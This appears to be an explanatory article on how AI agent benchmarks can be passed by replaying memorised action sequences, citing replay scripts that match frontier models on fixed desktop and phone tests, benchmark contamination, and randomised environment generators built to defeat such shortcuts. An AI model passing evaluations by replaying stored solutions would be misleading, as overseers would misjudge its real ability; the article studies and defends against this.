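# Randomised Environments and Mid-Task Changes as Tests of Whether AI Agents Adapt or Replay Memorised Solutions

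## What is a memorised strategy?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal in steps by taking in information, acting, and observing the result. Researchers and companies test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a way to check whether the agent succeeded. Many benchmarks set up each task identically every time, so an agent can pass by repeating what worked before, even if it doesn't respond to what it observes. A memorised strategy is a stored solution, or part of one, that succeeds only because the test repeats earlier conditions. Evaluators guard against such strategies by generating a different version of the task for every attempt, or by breaking or changing something while the agent is working.

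The worry is older than language models. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) described it in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* for Atari games, then a standard testing ground for AI. The original console had no source of randomness, so each game began in the same state and the same joystick inputs almost always led to the same outcome. Programs that had stored a good series of inputs reached state-of-the-art scores while ignoring the screen.

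### Environments, episodes and loops

An agent might be a courier robot that must carry a parcel from a lobby to one of three doors. Its environment is everything it acts on and observes, including the corridor, the doors and the parcel. An episode is one attempt, from the starting state to success, failure or a time limit. An observation is what the agent receives from the environment at a given moment (here a camera image), and an action is something the agent does to the environment (here a movement).

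Software environments work the same way. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. An observation is a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and an action is a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. A model's reasoning between moves does not count as an action, since it leaves the game unchanged.

Some environments come from a generator, a program that makes random choices, such as which door the courier must reach, within set rules. A number called the seed fixes those choices, so the same seed always produces the same door. An evaluator who always uses one seed therefore has a fixed test, even if the generator could produce many different ones.

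An open-loop agent acts without using what it observes during the episode. Its action at step t depends on t alone, so a_t = f(t). A closed-loop agent lets observations change its actions, so a_t = g(o_0, …, o_t), where o_0 to o_t are the observations so far. A test can fail to distinguish the two if the environment has no randomness and every episode starts in the same state. Replaying the actions from one successful closed-loop run then produces the same states in the same order, and so the same success. An open-loop agent can therefore pass any such test that a closed-loop agent can pass.

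D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, built such scripts for desktop and phone tasks. Their replay agent repeats a recorded successful run without looking at the screen. On two fixed benchmarks, it scored higher than the frontier model it had copied.

Agents with cameras also don't always use them. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. One policy reliably put a can of soup into a basket, but put it on the floor when the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left. To find out why, they recorded a model's internal activity during one task and wrote it back into the model in a different scene. When they did this to the model π0.5, it followed the path from the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes.

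Overwriting a model's activity can be expected to push the arm towards the old task, so the percentage alone proves little. The arm's destination is more informative. When the object was moved 10 to 15 centimetres in tests on a physical robot, the gripper closed at the recorded position in all 50 runs, even when nothing was there. The stored activity specified a place, regardless of where the object now was. Two other models followed the old path only a little over half the time, so the effect varies a good deal with the model's design.

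### Four things an agent can carry into a test

The crudest memorised strategy is an exact sequence of actions, such as eight metres forward, left, two metres forward. To show the danger, the ARC Prize Foundation released a script that scores 100% on all 25 public games of *ARC-AGI-3* by replaying human players' moves. A language model can memorise something similar during training. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software bugs with known human fixes, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some tasks.

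An agent can also rely on facts about one environment. A courier robot with a map of one building may choose every movement from what its camera shows and still get lost in the building next door. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found similar reliance in STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of popular websites. To reach a user's profile on the Reddit copy, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the current address. This works only while the site keeps the same address format. The rule suited the STeP developers' aim of automating fixed, known tasks, and it makes the 35.8% score misleading only if the score is read as a forecast for other websites.

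An agent can also learn a shortcut that works on every episode from one generator. Suppose the program that picks the courier's door always hangs a brighter lamp over the right one. A robot could then pass every episode by steering towards the brighter lamp, without learning anything about deliveries. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly distinguishes task-specific overfitting, which is preparing for the exact games in the test, from domain-specific overfitting, which is preparing for games of that type, for instance by training on large numbers of synthetic lookalikes.

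What evaluators usually hope to find is a general skill: reading door numbers, planning a path, going round things. This too comes from earlier experience. The difference lies in how far the conditions can move before it stops working, and that is a matter of degree. Researchers who knew three of the public ARC games wrote a harness, meaning the software and instructions around a model, and the foundation then tried it on the rest. On a variant of one further game it took Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another the model stayed at 0.0%. The strategies in that harness reached beyond the games they came from, though evidently not very far. (These scores date from spring 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% on semi-private games in September, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special test setup.)

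Carried-over knowledge can also hurt performance. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game about combining keys that GPT-5.5 tentatively identified as the arcade game Breakout, with bricks and a paddle. The model used its moves on the wrong mechanics.

A success rate on a fixed, known test does not separate any of the four. All of them can produce a pass. They come apart only when something changes, and how much has to change depends on what the agent carries:

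| What the agent carries | Same fixed environment | New draw from the same generator | Environment from outside the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action sequence | Passes | Passes only on a lucky draw | Fails |
| Facts about one environment | Passes | Fails where those facts have changed | Fails |
| Generator shortcut | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| General skill | Passes | Passes | Can pass |

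*AI Agents That Matter* turns this into a rule for benchmark designers: the more general the ability they claim to measure, the more the hidden test material should differ from what developers can see. For an agent meant to handle one task under changing conditions, designers should hide examples from changed conditions. For an agent meant to handle a whole domain, such as the web, they should hide tasks. Only one of the eight domain-wide benchmarks in the paper's survey had hidden tasks or a stated plan for them.

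While a fixed test stays secret, agents cannot have memorised its solutions, because neither they nor their training data have encountered its tasks. When a test is public, evaluators can only try to block the ways solutions could reach the agent. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) started every playthrough with a fresh agent process and a clean workspace. The agent played each game once and kept nothing from earlier playthroughs. This keeps out the agent's earlier notes but not what the model learned in training. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also withheld the benchmark's name and each game's identity, but a model might still recognise a public game from its look or behaviour. The near-perfect scores in that paper therefore apply only to the 25 public games.

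### A recording that checks the screen

Some agents store a whole procedure but still check the current state before they act. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) describes one for office software, where the same forms and reports recur. After an agent completes a task and a separate check confirms the result, EchoPath saves the clicks and keystrokes with small pictures of the buttons involved. When the task recurs, it first checks that the right application and starting state are present. Before each click, it searches the current screen for the saved picture, at sizes from half to double the original. It clicks only if the best match scores at least 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 and beats the runner-up by at least 0.02. Otherwise, a model searches for the button again. If the situation no longer fits the recording at all, the agent stops using it and plans from scratch.

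Zhao and colleagues had agents repeat 159 desktop tasks at a lower screen resolution, so that clicks at the old coordinates would tend to miss. The success rate on this second pass was 91.2% with GPT-5.5, 92.8% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 87.3% with Kimi K3. The median task with GPT-5.5 used about 20,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with roughly 572,000 for a first run.

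EchoPath's strategy is not memorised with respect to resolution, since a blind script would have struggled with the new one. But an agent had already solved these tasks once, and the resolution was the only thing the experimenters deliberately changed. EchoPath still takes each next step from the recording, and uses what it observes to decide where to click and whether to continue. Its choice of steps is therefore open-loop until it falls back on fresh planning, while its other decisions are closed-loop, so neither label fits the whole agent.

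It is more useful to ask which changes the agent can handle. Zhao and colleagues did not test broad changes to the interface, and they list rearranged toolbars among the likely weak points. The check on the starting state rejected only 39 of the 50 screens that did not fit the recording. A company that files the same report every Friday may still want this kind of replay, but the 91% does not measure how well the agent handles software it has not seen.

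### Two remedies

Varying the task before an episode gives each attempt a new configuration, which is one version of the task with every variable feature set. D'Oro and colleagues vary the opening screen, the visual theme and the data inside phone apps, so a recorded series of taps lands on the wrong parts of the screen.

For Atari games, Machado and colleagues thought that random starts alone were too weak, because the game still ran without randomness after the start and an agent could memorise a good sequence of actions for each one. They preferred to add randomness throughout the episode. Under their method, sticky actions, the game has a 25% chance at every step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised series of 20 moves, each different from the one before, then has a 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, chance of being carried out exactly. An agent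 that watches the screen can correct for the unwanted repeats.

For language-model agents, a change during the episode is usually more targeted, such as a tool that stops working or a file that disappears. The agent may not discover a change when it happens. In an example from *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators take a directory that an earlier successful run wrote to and make it read-only before the agent starts. Nobody tells the agent, and it finds out only by interacting with the system.

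The courier shows what each remedy buys. Its recorded route leads to one of the three doors.

- If the parcel always goes to that door, the robot succeeds every time.
- If the evaluator draws the door at random with equal chances, it succeeds one time in three.
- If an obstacle also blocks the recorded route in half the episodes, independently of the door, it succeeds in 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of them.

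A robot that reads the door numbers and steers round obstacles can succeed in every episode, as long as the obstacle leaves a way past. A few episodes are enough to distinguish it from the robot that replays a recorded route. The chance that the recorded route works five times in a row is 1 in 243 with random doors, and 1 in 7,776 with the obstacle added.

If the courier has three recorded routes and reads the parcel's label before it sets off, it succeeds every time even when the door is random, though it senses nothing from the lobby onwards. Adding the obstacle lowers its success rate to one in two. With a recorded detour for each door and a sensor that triggers the switch, it again succeeds every time, as long as the obstacle is always in the same place.

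## How well does blind replay score?

Atari games provided an early measure of how well a stored series of actions can score. Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, an algorithm some of them had written to exploit the lack of randomness in the Arcade Learning Environment, the software AI researchers use to run these games.

The Brute treats a game as a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node stands for one exact history of actions and screens. Without randomness, the same action from the same node always has the same result, so the Brute needs to try it only once. When an episode ends, the Brute works backwards along the path it took and updates its estimate for each action:

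q(h, a) = r + max_b q(h′, b)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, r is the points the action earned, and h′ is the history after that action. The estimate is r plus the best total found so far from h′ onward. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so the estimate includes only points the Brute has scored.

In the next episode, the Brute follows the best path it has found, with an occasional random action that may lead to a better one. It cannot try every sequence of actions, since a five-minute episode contains up to 3,600 decisions with 18 possible actions each. A sparse search can still work because a single joystick movement rarely matters much in most Atari games.

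The Brute records every screen, so it is not strictly blind, but it uses the screens only to label its position in the tree. In a game without randomness, these labels add no information because the actions so far already determine the screen.

In 2015, Bellemare and colleagues reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues cite that result, but their own comparison used a different protocol and only five games, and the Brute came first on two. On Freeway, it scored 1.1 points, while two learning algorithms each scored about 32.

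### What a little noise does to the Brute

Sticky actions attack the assumption on which the tree rests. If the agent chooses action a_t at step t, the game executes A_t, where

- A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς
- A_t = A_{t−1} with probability ς

A_{t−1} is the action that the game executed one step earlier, and ς is the stickiness. If the agent keeps requesting a new action, the average delay before that action takes effect is ς/(1 − ς) steps, or a third of a step at ς = 0.25. A step is one frame, a sixtieth of a second, so this delay is under six milliseconds.

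Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and two learning algorithms for 50 million frames per game, first with ς = 0 and then with ς = 0.25. DQN is a neural network that learns from screen images how valuable each action is. Sarsa is an older learning method, which they combined with hand-designed descriptions of the screen. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training:

| Game | Brute, ς = 0 | Brute, ς = 0.25 | Sarsa, ς = 0 | Sarsa, ς = 0.25 | DQN, ς = 0 | DQN, ς = 0.25 |
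|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

With the noise, the Brute lost more than 95% of its score on Asterix and about 90% on Space Invaders, the two games it had led. DQN lost at most 11% and scored slightly higher on two games. The noise was present throughout the Brute's training, but every unwanted repeat leads to a new history, for which the tree holds no information. The chance of returning to any particular history shrinks exponentially with its length, so more training helps very little.

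Machado and colleagues call the Brute the only algorithm that sticky actions substantially affected. This slightly understates the effect on Sarsa, which lost nearly a fifth of its score on Asterix and on Space Invaders. The delays that sticky actions cause can make a game harder even for an agent that watches the screen, so Sarsa's losses do not necessarily indicate memorisation, but that explanation is much less plausible for the Brute's 95% loss.

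A fixed test can rank a brittle agent above a robust one. Hausknecht and Stone showed this in 2015 with two versions of the same game-playing program, and Machado and colleagues reproduce the experiment. The version trained with random disturbances scored lower on the fixed games but held up better when the evaluators added mild noise.

### Why random starts were not enough

An evaluator could randomise only the opening, not the agent's actions. One method makes the agent wait a random number of steps before it can act. Another picks the starting position at random from a set that human players reached. Machado and colleagues concluded that methods like the Brute still perform well under both.

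Random starts multiply the number of recordings an agent needs by a fixed amount, while noise during the episode multiplies it again at each step. With 31 possible openings, the Brute needs 31 trees and 31 times as much searching, which a fast computer can do. If chance can send the game one of two ways at every step, 20 steps produce 2^20 histories, or about a million.

Random starts have other problems. Waiting at the start has no effect in Freeway. Human starting positions make scores hard to compare, since an agent that joins a game of Pong late can no longer score the full 21 points. But random starts leave the agent in full control of its actions, whereas sticky actions make it difficult to carry out a perfectly timed sequence, which an agent may legitimately want to do.

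Researchers can also add noise during an episode in several ways. Replacing the agent's action with a random one can be ruinous in Q\*bert, where a single wrong jump sends the player off a pyramid. Varying how long each action lasts is gentler, but the agent cannot respond to events until the action ends. With sticky actions, the agent can choose a new action at every step. In Q\*bert, it can release the joystick just before it lands on the edge, and the old action will probably end before it can do harm. A real-time connection with unpredictable delays would also defeat the Brute, but researchers with other hardware could not reproduce the results, and a fast enough connection would make the game predictable again.

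Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) made sticky actions a default setting in *Dopamine*, their toolkit for training game-playing agents. They found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow still scored higher. The toolkit's full default settings did change the ranking of four agents on Seaquest, but those settings also changed when an episode ends and how often an agent tries random actions, so sticky actions may not be the cause.

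### Replay on desktops and phones

The Brute had to find its action sequences by trial and error. D'Oro and colleagues got theirs from a frontier model. Their replay agent is a script of about one megabyte that holds the clicks, taps and keystrokes of one successful run per task. They took the recordings from whichever frontier model did best on the benchmark in question, and compared the script with that same model:

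| Benchmark | Source model | Source model's score | Replay agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop, fixed) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone, fixed) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone, varied) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The lead on OSWorld is half a percentage point, or about two of the benchmark's 369 tasks, so it is best read as a tie, though even a tie is remarkable for a blind script. On MobileWorld the lead is nearly nine points.

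The MobileWorld scores cover only 96 of the benchmark's 201 tasks. D'Oro and colleagues left out tasks that needed outside services for which they had no credentials or relied on servers they could not keep stable, as well as eight shopping tasks that failed for every model because of a fault in the app. Some of the 96 use the live internet, where the same taps may lead to different pages. If anything, this should have lowered the script's score.

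In DigiWorld, D'Oro and colleagues' own benchmark, the phone apps change between attempts. The few replays that worked were mostly of simple navigation tasks, such as logging out or opening the contact list, where the right button is in the same place every time. Replay failed almost completely on tasks that depended on the data, such as searching or filtering.

### Why a recording can beat its source

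A model that solves a task three times in ten may fail at any new attempt, but a script can be made from a single success. D'Oro and colleagues formalised this in a short proof. Suppose the source model succeeds on task i with probability p_i at each attempt, and that they record k independent attempts.

1. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k.
2. At least one attempt therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, and the script stores its actions.
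3. The test always starts in the same state and always responds to the same actions in the same way. The stored actions therefore succeed every time. If there is no successful run to store, the script fails.
4. The script's expected score on task i is therefore 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

Averaged over all N tasks, the expected score is

(1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

This is exactly the source model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

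If a model has a 30% chance of success in one attempt (its pass@1, so p = 0.3) and five attempts are recorded (k = 5), the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. The script's expected score is therefore 83%, compared with the model's 30%. With 13 recorded attempts, the script's expected score would be 99%. It is never below the model's, because (1 − p)^k is never larger than 1 − p. The two are equal if there is only one recorded attempt, or if the model always or never succeeds.

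Applying this formula to a whole benchmark's score can overstate how well the script does. A model that scores 30% overall may have a 30% chance on every task, in which case five recordings do give 83%. But if it solves 30% of the tasks every time and the rest never, the script also scores only 30%.

The MobileWorld result looks closer to this second pattern. If Gemini 3 Pro had a 32.7% chance of success on every task, replaying the successes from even two recorded attempts per task would be expected to score 1 − 0.673², or 55%, but the script scored 41.5%. Either the model tended to succeed on the same tasks each time, or some replays failed, or both. The same reasoning applies to OSWorld, where the script scored barely higher than its source.

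The proof needs four assumptions:

- Every attempt at a task starts in exactly the same state.
- The same actions always have the same results. On a real computer this includes timing, since a click can miss a button that has not loaded yet.
- The recorded attempts are independent, and the model's chance of success stays the same between them.
- The script receives the identity of the task, so that it can choose the right recording, and whoever built it could see which runs had passed.

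If a replayed recording works only with probability r, the script's expected score drops to r times pass@k. The script can then score lower than its source, especially when the source is already reliable.

The equivalence also counts against pass@k as a measure of computer use. Researchers originally used pass@k for code generation, where a tester can run each of a model's programs separately and discard the ones that fail. An agent that operates a computer can't discard its failed attempts in the same way. If its first attempt sends an email to the wrong person, a successful second attempt doesn't undo that. D'Oro and colleagues therefore argue that success in a single attempt is what matters to users.

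### Did the source model memorise anything?

None of this shows how Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.6% on OSWorld. The script works only because the model had already completed the tasks, whether by reading the screen, recalling similar material from its training, or both.

D'Oro and colleagues conclude at one point that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the right action sequence, which goes further than their experiment supports. The replay scores show that having the sequence is enough to pass, but not that the models that passed already had it. Their more careful claim, that nobody can separate an agent's skill from its earlier exposure to the solutions by its fixed-benchmark score alone, is easier to defend. They also say that the tasks in these benchmarks test real abilities, and that the environments around them need to change.

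On DigiWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7%, while replaying recordings of its own successful runs scored 6.9%. Most of its successes must therefore have involved some response to the data and screens in front of it.

The difference between 70.6% on OSWorld and 45.7% on DigiWorld may come from task difficulty rather than memorisation, because OSWorld consists of desktop tasks and DigiWorld of phone tasks. To measure memorisation on OSWorld, an evaluator would have to change the OSWorld tasks themselves and run the same model on both versions.

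### Replaying a robot hand

Physical tasks are harder to repeat exactly, even in a simulator. *DexArena* (Ping, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 30 short tasks for simulated robot hands, such as opening a drawer or placing a nut on a bolt. Human operators performed the tasks using a virtual-reality headset and gloves, while software recorded target positions for all the robot's joints 20 times a second. The researchers accepted 4,112 successful demonstrations. They then restored the starting state of each one in a fresh copy of the simulator and sent the recorded commands again, with no feedback from the scene. The replay succeeded for 3,222, or 78%.

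Success rates varied widely between tasks. Replays of opening and closing tasks succeeded 98% of the time, including all 110 recordings of opening a drawer. Replays of insertion and assembly tasks succeeded 65% of the time. The worst task was scooping up a tomato with a spoon, where only 118 of 311 recordings (38%) worked when replayed.

The researchers added no noise, turned on the simulator's deterministic settings, and used the same version for recording and replay. However, they could not save and restore the simulator's internal information about surfaces in contact, so each replay began from a slightly different state. When fingers grip, push or slide an object, such a difference can grow until the object is too far out of place for the recorded movements to work. A human operator would have seen the spoon drifting and corrected it.

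The pattern across tasks fits this explanation. Replays worked less often on tasks where a hand spent more of the time touching the main object, with a rank correlation of −0.58 over the 30 tasks. The amount of error a task allows probably matters too. The hand touched the lunch box for 78% of the recorded frames and the charger plug for 80%, yet 99% of the lunch box replays worked and only 62% of the plug replays. The lunch box lid only has to swing past 90 degrees, while the plug has to be within nine millimetres of the socket's centre line, at the right depth and nearly straight.

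If recordings of an AI model worked on replay only as often as these human ones, the script's expected score in the earlier example would fall from 83% to about 65% (0.78 × 0.83). A model that succeeded 90% of the time would then score higher than a replay of its own recordings.

The 78% is not directly comparable with the 71.1% on OSWorld, because Ping and colleagues replayed only runs that had already succeeded, whereas the OSWorld score also counts tasks with no successful run to copy. Zhao and colleagues likewise tested EchoPath only on tasks with a stored procedure. On a similar repeat test, an agent that received earlier runs as examples but planned every step afresh succeeded 91.8% of the time, about as often as EchoPath with GPT-5.5, but used nearly 29 times as many tokens on the median task. Planning afresh therefore did not clearly improve success on tasks that the agent had already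 solved and that came back almost unchanged.

Ping and colleagues also trained six kinds of robot controller on demonstrations that had passed the replay test. The best, based on the GR00T model, averaged 61.4% over the 30 tasks, compared with 84% for blind replay if every task counts equally. The comparison is unfair to the trained controllers because they had to handle new object positions, whereas a replay starts with every object exactly where it was in the recording. Even so, a controller called ACT scored 44% on the tomato task, slightly more than the 38% for blind replay.

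## How are randomised test environments built?

The replay agent of D'Oro and colleagues failed on DigiWorld because the apps change between attempts. Each new version of a task needs a starting state, an instruction that fits it and a way to recognise success. Nobody will look at most versions before an agent does, so a generator has to produce all three. Researchers call this method procedural generation.

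### From a seed to a playable task

Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, describe an early generator for language-model agents. It covers 116 tasks in 20 real Android apps on an emulated phone. One task asks the agent to send a text message, and the steps from seed to task are short enough to follow in full:

1. The designers choose the axes of variation, the features that will differ between attempts. Here these are the phone number and the wording of the message.
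2. The program uses the seed to draw a value for each.
3. It assembles the starting state. It sets the phone's clock to 15 October 2023 and empties the message database.
4. It writes the instruction by inserting the number and the wording into a fixed sentence.
5. It derives the success check from the same two values. When the agent stops, the program searches the message database for a text with that wording to that number.
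6. It excludes cases that would make a bad test. Emptying the database already does some of this, since a matching text from an earlier episode could otherwise count as a success.

The fifth step, writing the check, takes most of the work. A fixed test has one known outcome to check for, but a check for a randomised test has to be right for any values the program might draw, including combinations the designer never thought of. Rawles and colleagues mostly read the result from the phone's files and databases, which change less from one draw to the next than the screen does.

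Random distractors complicate the sixth step. Another task asks which events the calendar holds on a certain date. The program adds unrelated events to the calendar so that the agent has to search, but an unrelated event on that date would change the right answer. The task definition therefore excludes distractors from that date, so the program doesn't have to discard unsuitable draws afterwards.

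### Three kinds of generator

Generators differ mainly in how much they randomise. The more a generator randomises, the more ways it can produce a broken task.

| Kind of generator | What it can vary | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Templates with parameters | Names, numbers, dates and stored data, within tasks that people designed | Values that do not fit together, or a success check that is wrong for some of them |
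| Worlds and games built from rules | Layout, objects, the order of events, sometimes the rules themselves | Unwinnable or lopsided combinations, and instructions that do not match the game |
| Environments written by language models | Almost anything, including the software | Broken links, contradictory data, missing steps |

AndroidWorld is of the first kind. Its templates can produce millions of different goals, but a text-message task always uses the same app with the same look. D'Oro and colleagues criticise it for varying only the task's parameters and for having no automatic check that every generated task is sound. Rawles and colleagues relied instead on six volunteers with programming experience, who went through the tasks and found more than 30 bugs. A language model drafted some of the question tasks. Its drafts had missing fields, invented fields and vague instructions, but editing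 them could still be quicker than writing a task from scratch.

An environment generated from rules can change the problem itself. In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present MIRAGE-World, a set of navigation, cooking and dungeon tasks with a new layout in each episode. To ensure that each dungeon can be won, the generator works backwards from the end. It picks the final enemy, chooses a weapon that works against it, and scatters the materials for that weapon across the levels. It then sets the enemy's health to match the weapon's strength.

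This is one form of solvability check, meaning evidence that a generated task can be completed. Fu and colleagues also asked five people to try a sample of tasks. With accurate guidance, they succeeded on 96% of navigation tasks, 89% of cooking tasks and 61% of dungeons. Human success rates are only a rough test of solvability because a player can lose a winnable game, so the failed dungeons may still have been solvable.

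*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach, generating games freely and then rejecting some of them. Its program creates two-player card games with betting. It randomly chooses the deck, the hand sizes, the betting order and a graph of phases that determines what can happen at each stage. Each component comes with a description of its rules, and the program combines these into a rulebook for the players. A seed and the stored generator settings are enough to recreate a game exactly.

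Many combinations make poor games, so Shadarevian and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes of random play on each candidate. They rejected it if any of these held:

- Players made more than ten moves each on average.
- One seat won more than 65% of the episodes that had a winner.
- More than 40% of the game's conditions were nearly always true or nearly always false.
- More than 20% of its phases came up in fewer than 5% of episodes.
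- The rulebook contained a branch that could never occur.

About one in six seeds passed (2,000 of 12,351). From these, the researchers picked 50 games that differed as much as possible from one another.

Random play catches lopsided games but misses subtler faults. For example, the published rulebook for seed 4643 describes a game with an eight-card deck. Six cards go to the players at the start, and the players draw the last two between betting rounds, just before one of them secretly becomes the "Sage". A later rule lets the Sage look at a card in the deck, which is always empty by then. The rule is harmless but has no effect, and the game still passed every test. After the tournament, Shadarevian and colleagues found more serious faults: an engine bug, and 12 rulebooks that gave the wrong moment for deducting a hidden cost. When they reran matches with the corrections, no model moved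 by more than one rank.

*AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds its worlds partly by rules and partly with a language model. The model reads a hand-made text adventure and writes a new one with its own objects, characters, quests and laws. People fix only the basic categories, such as areas and objects, and the way the game runs. The program then draws the map and distributes the contents at random. To find errors, it has simple agents play the game, some choosing actions at random, and sends any crash back to the model for repair. People also play the games.

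A new game might still resemble something the tested models know. Before play, the researchers asked language models multiple-choice questions about the game's world and dropped any game on which the models scored above a set threshold. On Remnant, one of the games they kept, GPT-5 answered 36.5% of the questions correctly before play and 71.3% after 500 steps. Most of what it needed to know was evidently not in its training data. However, the filter tests knowledge of facts, so a game with a familiar style of quest could still pass.

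### When a language model writes everything

A language model can also write a whole environment, including the pages, database, tasks and success checks. The result often looks right but does not work. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 generated websites with a total of 6,842 tasks. The sites had an average of 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed, so even a perfect agent would have scored below 50%.

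The sites' defects fall into four types. Structural defects are broken links and unreachable pages. Semantic defects are invalid values or placeholder text. Consistency defects are contradictions between pages, such as two different prices for the same product. Feasibility defects are missing buttons or steps that a task requires. Feasibility defects were among the rarer types but the most likely to block a task, so the number of defects is a poor measure of how usable a site is. After automatic checks and repairs, 94.8% of the tasks were possible. That is good enough for training, which was the sites' purpose, but in a test even a perfect agent could complete only about 95% of the tasks.

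Other projects change the order of work to avoid such defects. In *Agent World Model* (2026), the language model writes the tasks first, then only the data and tools they need. The success check can also return "environment error" rather than "agent error", so that a broken environment need not count against the agent. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) gives each task a program that first tests whether the task is valid and later checks the agent's result. Using one program for both saves effort, but if it encodes the task incorrectly, both checks will be wrong in the same way.

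None of this proves that an agent can finish the task. *Agent-World* (2026) addresses this by keeping a task only if an agent completes it at least twice. The remaining tasks are almost certainly solvable, but the filter also removes tasks that are solvable but hard. If the agent gets five attempts, a task it solves half the time has an 81% chance of being kept, while one it solves a tenth of the time has an 8% chance. A benchmark built this way would contain few tasks that the filtering agent finds difficult, which is a problem if the benchmark is meant to test that agent's successors.

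*ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a generator of machine-learning research tasks, requires only that the environment runs and its settings are valid. Of 914 candidates, 555 passed. GPT-5 then attempted each of these up to 256 times and produced a valid solution to 483. The remaining 72 may be very hard or impossible, and GPT-5's failures don't show which. Even the initial check is difficult for worlds that consist of generated video, because there is no program to run. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that executable tests can hardly assess the correctness of such worlds.

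### DigiWorld and its four axes

DigiWorld uses templates, but it also varies what surrounds the task. D'Oro and colleagues wrote its 15 Android apps themselves, covering email, banking, shopping, ride-hailing and other everyday uses. Owning the code lets them change an app's appearance and starting screen as well as its data. The apps support 387 scenarios, which are task templates such as sending an amount of money to a recipient. Four features vary independently:

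- The task parameters, such as 50 or 200 dollars, and Alice or Bob.
- The data profile, meaning everything in the app's database. One account may have three contacts and another fifty.
- The theme, which sets colours, fonts and spacing.
- The starting screen, for example the home page or the settings.

Filling the templates with values gives over 4,300 concrete tasks, or about 11 per scenario. Each app has roughly ten data profiles, ten themes and ten starting screens. If everything went with everything, there would be around 4.3 million configurations. DigiWorld has over 3.2 million, because some tasks do not work with some data profiles. (The tens are rounded, so the difference is not an exact rejection rate.)

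DigiWorld runs three automatic checks before any agent starts, because nobody can inspect millions of configurations by hand. The example below uses the task "send 200 dollars to Bob", with invented account details, to show the purpose of each check.

The coherence check makes sure that anything the task adds to the app agrees with what is already there. For example, if the task adds a payment request from Bob, the request has to belong to the account's owner, and its date should fit the existing history. The developers therefore write placeholders, which the program fills in from the data profile. If they had copied a user number from another profile, the request would belong to someone who doesn't exist in this one.

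The program then checks whether the task is feasible by comparing its requirements with the profile. A task may require that a record exists, that there are enough records of a certain kind, that a list has room, or that a number is high enough. A transfer, for example, requires a balance of at least the amount being sent. A balance of 120 dollars is enough for a transfer of 50 dollars but not for one of 200, so the program has to check each combination of task and profile. It also derives some requirements from the placeholders. If a placeholder refers to the first room in the smart-home app, the profile must contain a room.

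Finally, the triviality check runs the success check on the starting state, before the agent acts. If the success check searches for a $200 payment to Bob and the history already contains one from last month, the task counts as complete from the start, so DigiWorld excludes that profile.

Four profiles would fare as follows:

| Profile | Balance | Bob in the app's records? | Earlier payment of 200 dollars to Bob? | Outcome |
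|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 dollars | Yes | No | Kept |
| B | 120 dollars | Yes | No | Rejected as impossible |
| C | 500 dollars | No | No | Rejected as impossible |
| D | 500 dollars | Yes | Yes | Rejected as already complete |

If an evaluator used all four equally often, a perfect agent would score 50%, since it would fail on B and C. An agent that did nothing would score 25%, because it would pass on D. The usable scale would therefore run from 25% to 50% instead of from 0% to 100%, and the evaluator could not tell this from the final percentage.

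D'Oro and colleagues' feasibility and triviality checks, as they describe them, work on pairs of a task and a data profile, of which there are at most about 43,000. The figure of "3.2 million verified configurations" is therefore justified only if no theme or starting screen can make a task impossible. This is plausible, but the checks would miss a theme with unreadable text. They would also miss a fault in an app's software, such as the one that spoiled eight of MobileWorld's shopping tasks, because the rules describe the data and not the route through the app. The checks remove tasks that are certainly broken, but they don't show that the rest can be completed.

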